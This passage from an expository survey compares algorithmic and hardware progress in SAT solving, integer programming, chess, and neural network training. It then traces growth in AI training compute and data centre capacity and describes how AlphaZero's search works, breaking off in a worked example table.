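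The results can still show something about why a theorem holds. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot be placed in either part. The search gives no simple explanation of why the four numbers are always divided this way.

Mathematicians had explained much of the hexagon result before the computer search. By 2006, two of them had independently proved that every large enough set of points contains an empty hexagon, and later work showed that 1,717 points were enough. The computer was needed to show that 30 were enough. Heule and Scheucher also noticed that the solver was discarding some of the conditions in their formula and worked out why: if a convex hexagon contains one particular empty triangle, there must be an empty hexagon somewhere.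 They used this fact to shorten the formula.

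## Faster machines or better algorithms

The cleanest way to separate the effects of faster computers from those of better programs is to run old programs on a new machine and new programs on an old one. This is difficult because old software often fails to start on a modern computer, and modern software needs more memory than most old computers had. Researchers have done it for SAT solvers and, in part, for the programs businesses use to plan schedules and deliveries.

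### SAT solvers on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 with a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor and on one bought in 2019 with Xeon processors running at up to 3 gigahertz. Each solver got 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 logical formulas taken from solver competitions. Working copies of the old solvers were hard to find.

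| Solver | Year | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. In one-to-one comparisons, the new solvers won eight of nine (the paper counts seven). But if a formula counts as solved when any solver in the group solved it, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

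These results can't be divided into percentage shares for hardware and algorithms, because the shares depend on which improvement is counted first, and the data provide no basis for choosing an order. Replacing both the solvers and the computer raised the average from 53 formulas to 191, a gain of 138. If the computer is replaced first, it adds 27 formulas and the solvers then add 111, which gives hardware 20% of the credit. If the solvers are replaced first, they add 41 and the computer then adds 97, which gives hardware 70%.

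Faster computers and better solvers reinforce each other because their speedups multiply while the time limit stays the same. Suppose an old solver on an old computer needs ten hours for a formula, and a new solver and a new computer would each make the job 20 times as fast. Either one alone cuts the time to 30 minutes, which is still over the limit, but together they cut it to 90 seconds.

Some programs also gain far more than others from a faster machine. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve three more formulas and siege 56 more. MapleSat19, which had won the main solver competition of 2019, was the best of the new solvers on the new computer and the worst on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. If so, the algorithm side of this comparison already includes some of the progress in hardware.

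Differences between solvers also reflect the quality of their programming. To compare the methods more directly, the researchers ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, each following the approach of a different period. Knuth's plain backtracking solver, which undoes its last choice at a dead end and learns nothing from it, did not benefit from the faster hardware, solving six formulas on the old computer and four on the new one. The version that learns from dead ends solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one, about three times as many.

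Two decisions by Fichte and colleagues probably made the contest closer. They chose formulas that the old solvers had some chance of solving, which excluded problems that only new methods can handle. They also left out solvers that use several cores at once, although much of the improvement in processors since 2005 has come from extra cores.

### Integer programming

A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan within a set of limits, where every cost and limit is expressed as a weighted sum. An example is finding the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. In an integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

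A solver begins by ignoring the whole-number rule. If the cheapest plan uses 3.4 trucks, the solver splits the problem into two cases, at most three trucks and at least four, and solves each one, still ignoring the rule. Dropping the rule never raises the lowest possible cost, so each answer is a lower limit on the cost of any whole-number plan in that case. If the solver has already found a whole-number plan that costs less than this limit, it can skip the case. It can also add cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude some fractional plans but no whole-number ones, so that it needs fewer splits.

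*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (Mazumder and Radchenko, 2016) quotes estimates that better software made integer programming 780,000 times as fast between 1991 and 2015, and that hardware became 570,000 times as fast between 1993 and 2015. Multiplying the two gives a combined speedup of about 450 billion times.

The hardware half of that calculation is misleading because it matches the growth of the world's fastest supercomputer, which reached about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 2015 partly by using far more processors than an ordinary solver can use effectively. Someone who solved integer programs on a desktop computer got far less than a 570,000-fold gain.

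The software half has a sounder basis, because researchers can run successive versions of a commercial solver on the same machine. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe one such test on 1,892 problems, in which speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years. They point out that the head of a solver company designed the test and had an interest in showing rapid progress. The time limit biased the results in the other direction. When a solver failed to finish within 30,000 seconds, the test recorded its time as 30,000 seconds, which made the older versions look faster than they were.

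Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made a more careful comparison in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern desktop computer and, for each problem, compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. On problems that both could finish within a day, the new solvers were about nine times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for integer programs. To measure the hardware separately, they ran one old solver on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on the modern computer, which was about 20 times as fast, though the figure varied from 16 to nearly 47 between problems. Together, hardware and software therefore made linear programming about 180 times as fast and integer programming about 1,000 times.

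A 50-fold gain in 20 years averages 22% a year, while a 780,000-fold gain in 24 years averages 76%. The periods differ, and some of the largest improvements came before 2001. Grötschel and Nešetřil (2023), in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, report an almost tenfold speedup for the one version that introduced cutting planes on a large scale in the late 1990s.

The 50-fold figure also leaves out the problems on which solvers improved most. In a standard collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took 104 seconds on them. The size of that speedup is unknown because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed. If each failure is counted as finishing at the time limit, the average speedup on the collection is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If each failure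 is counted as ten times a 24-hour limit, the speedup is 1,647. Koch and colleagues used this example to show that a researcher can get almost any speedup by choosing the scoring rule.

Speedups also vary enormously between problems, which averages don't show. The next table compares old solvers on the Pentium III with new solvers on the modern computer, so hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 20 in each speedup. "Cases" are the subproblems created by splitting a problem.

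| Problem | Cases, old | Cases, new | Time, old | Time, new | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 57 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 209 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 411 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 13,700 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 32 hours | 2.7 seconds | 43,725 |

Better software sped up the solution of the problem mas76 by a factor of only about three, but for neos1171737 the factor was about 2,000, because the new solver found the best plan and proved it optimal without splitting the problem.

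Faster machines alone would have helped the old solvers very little. Giving them 24 hours instead of two, 12 times as long, let them solve only 14 more problems. Koch and colleagues also think that hardware and software have begun to develop in different directions in this field. New methods reduce the number of cases, while new processors mainly offer more cores, which are useful only when there are many cases to divide among them.

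Hardware still determines which methods people can use. A linear program published in 2008 had 29 million variables, and the only suitable methods needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few computers had. The first solution took 139 days in 2009, and a large modern machine later took 16.5 hours. Graphics chips may bring a similar change. None of the leading solvers used them in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that they are increasingly effective for linear programs.

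### Modern chess programs on old computers

Michael Hippke estimated in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) that the chess program Stockfish would play at the level of the world champion on a 1994 home computer with a 100-megahertz 486 processor. Deep Blue had needed special-purpose chips to reach that level. Hippke also found that programs that score positions with neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than older kinds of program do.

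Part of the apparent improvement in chess algorithms since 1994 is due to later hardware. Stockfish's developers test each small change by having versions of the program play many thousands of games on volunteers' computers. Nobody had that much computing power to spare in 1994, so a programmer then may not have been able to write Stockfish.

Katja Grace's 2013 comparison of hardware and algorithmic gains covered chess, Go, physics simulations, integer programming and SAT solvers. Hernandez and Brown summarise it as finding that the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much strength faster hardware should have added and credited the rest to software, so any error in the hardware estimate also affects the software estimate. Grace regarded the results as optimistic, since people tend to measure progress in fields where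 there has been a lot of it.

### Improvements on paper

Most algorithms attract much less effort than those for chess and SAT solving. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms, each a group of methods for one task. According to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware for inputs of a million items, and many others had stagnated.

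A better algorithm often helps more on larger inputs, because its number of steps grows more slowly. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, and a good one takes about n log₂ n. For ten items that is 100 steps against 33, a factor of three. For a million items it is 10¹² against 2 × 10⁷, a factor of 50,000.

Some theoretical advances make no practical difference. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and much of the theory of what computers cannot do quickly relied on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers it to 1.9992. This reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008, which for a billion numbers is 1.017, a saving of less than 2%. Even that saving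 assumes that a step of the new method takes no longer than a step of the old one. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new method to halve the work. The result matters because it refutes the assumption about the exponent.

Algorithms can also get faster in practice with little new theory. Koch and colleagues found few theoretical advances in linear programming between 2001 and 2020, and credited much of the ninefold speedup to preparing the problems better and handling their many zeros more efficiently.

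### Training neural networks with less computation

A neural network rarely has an exact answer to reach, so researchers fix a score and count the operations needed to train a network to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 a newer design could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. The newer design made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and used half as many operations on each pass.

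The 44-fold figure depends on where AlexNet's training stopped. The network came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's error at predicting text depends on its size, the amount of text it learned from, and the date. They attributed any improvement explained by the date to better algorithms. By this measure, the computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study, probably this one. Even at the central rate, Ho and colleagues found that increased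 computation had improved language models more than better algorithms had.

This formula, like a line fitted to chess ratings, can easily count gains from algorithms as gains from computation, or the reverse. According to one published critique, correcting for this would shrink the total by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the estimated progress. At 2.8-fold a year, training should have become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements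 together saved only a factor of 7.9, because their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total below 100.

They found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. Before 2017, language models were usually LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. The transformer, introduced that year, lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

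A new design's advantage can grow with the amount of computation, even if neither design changes. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is the amount of computation and b is larger than a. Leaving constants aside, the old design needs C^(b/a) operations to match what the new one does with C, so the new design's advantage is a factor of C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20% larger than a, this factor grows tenfold whenever C grows 100,000-fold.

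Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to the amount of computation used in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the transformer of the time reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contributed 2.6. The product is about 3,360, within a factor of seven of the original estimate. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

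The measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. If a developer keeps the same modern design and trains it with more computation each year, the developer's models appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM. The same models show no yearly gain over an ordinary transformer, because their advantage stays constant at twofold.

The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 352-fold saving comes from extending a trend to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger or more, so a small error in the exponents would change it a great deal. The study also stops in 2023 and did not test better training data, which may have contributed much of the remaining gap. But the transformer's growing advantage appeared within the experiments themselves, and this is a problem for forecasts that treat computation and algorithms as separate sources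 of progress. If developers could no longer increase the computation they use, progress in algorithms would probably slow too. They might also overlook methods that work well at large scale but look unremarkable in small tests.

### The falling price of a given score

Users care more about the cost of running a model than the cost of training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that gave the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

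Earlier studies found that the price per token fell by up to 1,000-fold a year. Those figures overstate the saving, because recent models often write out long chains of reasoning, which uses many more tokens for the same question. The decline also varied with difficulty. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The software figures are based on only 21 prices.

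Cheaper chips and tighter profit margins account for part of the decline. The researchers removed the effect of margins by looking at models that anyone may download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attributed to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. A distilled model is cheap to run partly because someone else has already paid to train the large one.

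The cost of reaching any fixed score fell, but the cost of running the best models rose between three- and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science benchmark was associated with higher spending per question. The software and mathematics scores depended much less on spending.

Estimates of algorithmic progress still disagree widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability without using a fitted formula and still got a very wide range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates, one for running models and three for training them, into a central figure of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Over ten years, the low end would make AI about 70 times as efficient and the high end about 600 million times.

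## Computing power used to train AI since 1959

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is much easier to measure than progress in algorithms, so forecasters often use it to track AI. Samuel's checkers program needed 8 to 10 hours on an IBM 704 to learn to play better than he did. Knight rated that computer at 10,670 operations a second, so the training took 3 to 4 × 10^8 operations. The largest known training run, for xAI's language model Grok 4 (July 2025), took about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI.

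The computing power used to train AI has grown by a factor of more than 10^18 since 1959, or 60 doublings in 66 years. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of between 10^12 and 10^14, depending on how one counts operations. The rest came from spending far more on each training run, and nearly all of that increase in spending is recent.

### How researchers estimate training compute

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which used two methods to estimate how much computation went into training AI systems. It gave the estimates in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

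The first method counts the operations in the model. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, does about 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions to process one picture. Training roughly triples the work, because the program then goes backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times:

1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

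OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it started from less rounded numbers.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of about a third:

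2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 1/3 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 operations

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, within 8% of the first estimate. The methods usually agree less closely. For a Google project that used one neural network to design others, the estimates were 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

Developers now often publish too little information for either method. In those cases, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose training compute is known. When its researchers tested this on models left out of the fit, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. These estimates can't serve as evidence that more computation produces better models, because that assumption is built into the method.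 Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering.

All these figures cover only the final training run and exclude failed attempts and preliminary experiments. At OpenAI, that excluded work probably took more computation in 2024 than the final runs did.

### Two years, then three and a half months

*AI and Compute* covered 15 systems. From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of October 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. A year after publication, OpenAI added ten older results, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, and collapses in AI funding had little visible effect on the trend.

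Computing per dollar has doubled about every 20 months on average since 1959, so a two-year doubling time for training compute means that the typical budget for a training run can barely have grown in half a century. Training runs grew because the same money bought more computing. The older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but an error of that size changes a doubling time measured over 53 years by just a few months.

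Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated the measurement in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), using 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They found a doubling time of about 21 months before 2010, similar to the earlier result, and of nearly six months afterwards, which was longer than the earlier result.

The two datasets are consistent. When Sevilla and colleagues limited theirs to the years between AlexNet and the end of 2017, the doubling time was 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. AlphaGo Zero used far more computation than other systems of its time, and by one estimate GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. A trend line that ends at AlphaGo Zero is therefore much steeper than one that continues to 2022, which includes several years when the record hardly rose.

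Sevilla and colleagues preferred another explanation, that two trends had become mixed. In late 2015 a few companies began spending much more on showpiece systems such as AlphaGo. Excluding those systems, training compute doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterward. Training compute for the showpieces started about a hundred times higher and then doubled about every ten months. The weakness of this explanation is that the researchers first picked out the large systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match.

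A 2024 update by Epoch AI used three times as much data and defined the frontier more simply, as any model among the ten largest when it came out. Training compute for these models grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018. After that, it was 4.2-fold a year without the Go programs AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, and 3.3-fold with them. Most of the two programs' computation went into playing games to generate training data, which is a good reason to treat them separately from language models.

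The researchers tentatively suggest that growth was fast before the slowdown because early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could use more of it. Beyond about 10^22 operations, developers needed large clusters built for the purpose.

| Source | Period | Systems covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959–2012 | Well-known results | About 2 years |
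| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2009 | Milestone systems | 21 months |
| OpenAI | 2012–17 | Well-known results | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2012–17 | Milestone systems | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2012–22 | Milestone systems | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | 2010–24 | Notable models | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2020 | Largest language models | 5.2 months |

### The largest runs and data centres

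The computing power used to train language models grew even faster at first, about 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, because it started from a low level. It caught up with that of the largest AI systems around the middle of 2020. Since then, the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six.

Grok 4 is almost certainly no longer the model trained with the most computation. At fivefold annual growth, a training run in late 2026 would use nearly ten times as much. Grok 4 has held the record among known runs since July 2025 mainly because developers stopped publishing the details needed to estimate computation, so the most recent part of the trend rests on little data.

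Data centres are harder to hide, and Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. It gives the capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI put the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in its dashboard of November 5, 2026.

| Date | Largest known AI data centre | H100-equivalents |
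|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

The record doubled about every seven months between August 2024 and the middle of 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slightly slower rate for leading systems between 2019 and 2025, with a doubling every nine months. The planned sites suggest that growth will slow. At seven months per doubling, the largest site in January 2028 would have about six million H100-equivalents. If the largest site is Hyperion, the doubling time between now and then will be more than ten months. Someone could still announce a bigger site, but a gigawatt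 data centre takes about two years to build, so construction would have to be under way already.

In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta, which then had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. If Colossus 2 is equally efficient, it could complete more than 90. In 100 days of training a single model, it could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations, a dozen times as many as Grok 4 needed. However, its owner rents part of the site to other companies and may never use all of it for a single run.

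### Cheaper chips, larger budgets and longer runs

A fivefold yearly increase in training compute has to come from more operations per dollar, more dollars, or both. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Their product is 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The chip figure covers sales since 2023, while the training compute figure starts in 2020. Any yearly improvement in chips between 1.15-fold and 1.7-fold would also have put the total inside the interval of four to six. The cost figure depends on the period too. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest runs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016, charging each run for the share of the hardware's useful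 life it used. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, that would allow training compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

Part of the extra money pays for longer training runs, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. The training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the 3.5-fold yearly growth in spending by 1.4 gives a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending per day of training.

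| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 24% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 20% |
| More spending per day of training | 2.5 | 55% |
| All three together | 5.2 | 100% |

Higher spending, including spending on longer training runs, accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply, and they don't add up exactly due to rounding.

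Epoch AI has also split the growth into the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. It attributes 40% to 48% of the growth to using more chips and about a third to longer runs. That third is more than the fifth calculated above, but Epoch AI's estimate covers growth since 2018. The split leaves out better utilisation, which contributed perhaps 7%, based on only 22 models.

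### How well earlier trends predicted later runs

In 2018 OpenAI argued that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon. New AI chips were coming, researchers were finding ways to use more chips at once, and the largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to serve users and could move some of it to training.

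Training compute kept growing after AlphaGo Zero, but much more slowly. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run in July 2025 would have taken about 2 × 10^31 operations, nearly 50,000 times as many as Grok 4 took. OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

The 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold growth has been much more accurate so far. Epoch AI first tested it on past models. Starting from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020, these rates give between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. This was an easy test, because the data used to estimate the rates included GPT-4. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have chosen a rate between 3.2 and 6.9 and predicted between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.

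Grok 4 is a fairer test because it appeared more than a year after the estimate. Extending the same two lines from GPT-3 to July 2025 gives between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 is within that range. A forecaster can reasonably start with four- to fivefold growth for the next year or two, then adjust it for known obstacles.

### What could slow the growth

Run length will probably stop growing first, for the same reason that it can make sense to delay buying a computer. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. Together they improve about fourfold a year, doubling every 5.9 months. Dividing the doubling time by ln 2 gives 8.6 months, and a run longer than that would produce a better model if it started later and finished on the same date.

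On current trends, the longest training runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and rises to 12 months if algorithms improve only twofold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, yearly growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

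Power is a constraint mainly because it takes time to supply. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's data centres drew on about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to a 17-fold rise in computing capacity, from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A developer can spread a training run over several sites to avoid needing all the power in one place, but the chips then have to exchange data over longer distances.

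Growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's total stock of AI computing power will eventually grow at that rate too. Training runs that grow fivefold a year would then double their share of it annually. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s. At the efficiency Lee assumed for the Atlanta site, these could do about 15,000 GPT-4-sized runs a year. Training Grok 4 took as much computing as about 24 such runs, or less than 0.2% of that total. If the largest run's share doubled every year, it would need the entire stock after about nine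 years. Chip production therefore limits how many large runs and users the world can support long before it limits the size of the largest run.

Money is the more serious limit, because a single company has to pay for each training run along with its other expenses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If these rates held and Anthropic grew as fast as OpenAI, the two companies' share would rise from 20% to about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the world total.

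To keep that total growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with cheaper chips. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. After seven doublings, it would exceed today's entire output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth could continue only if AI greatly speeds up the economy itself. Some forecasters expect that to happen, but they need separate evidence, because the past growth of training compute came from a rising share of ordinary investment.

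Spending on computing has kept growing so far. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the increase went to higher prices rather than extra capacity, since the rental price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026.

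These limits will probably slow growth within a few years, but they are unlikely to stop it. A company with a fixed budget can still buy better chips each year, add them to the ones it has, and use a larger share of its capacity for training. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve users.

### From computing power to capability

Forecasting capability from training compute also requires an estimate of how much a model improves when its developer uses more computation. Epoch AI calls compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities and attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to larger scale. Within a single generation of models, however, the link between compute and capability can be weak.

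OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though the company's spending on research computing was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that money went into experiments and better methods of training models after their initial training on text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, which learned from more data than any earlier model, was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

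AI capability has also begun to improve faster without a change in the growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning gained only six points a year. A forecast based only on the steady fivefold growth in training compute would have missed this change. The index's scale is arbitrary, but the choice of scale can't easily explain a rate that more than doubled.

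Important ideas can take very little computing power to test. OpenAI estimated that the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, published a few months later, took about 18,000 times as much.

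## Search guided by trained networks

AlphaGo Zero used most of its computation to play games against itself. Those games trained a neural network to pick out promising moves, so the program could ignore nearly all the others. The network rejects moves that resemble ones that turned out badly, so it can wrongly reject a good move. But it saves far more work than alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move only after proving that it cannot affect the result.

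### How AlphaZero learned to search

The methods that worked in chess did not work well in Go. A position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody had found good rules of thumb for the game, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, therefore learned first from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, AlphaZero, learned each game starting from only the rules and random play.

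AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a score that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play to a position that the network has not yet scored, scores it, and adds the result to the averages of the moves that led there.
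2. At every turn along the line, the program picks a move that combines a high average score, a high probability from the network and few visits so far.
3. After the simulations, the program plays one of the moves, favouring those with the most visits, and starts again from the new position until the game ends.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to each move's share of the visits, and its scores closer to the final results.

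AlphaGo Zero's rule for the second step adds a bonus to each move's average score. Leaving out a constant, the bonus is P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to that move and N is the number of visits to all moves. Suppose a position has three moves and the program has run 16 simulations:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average score | Bonus | Total |
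|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 11 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 30% | 4 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| C | 10% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

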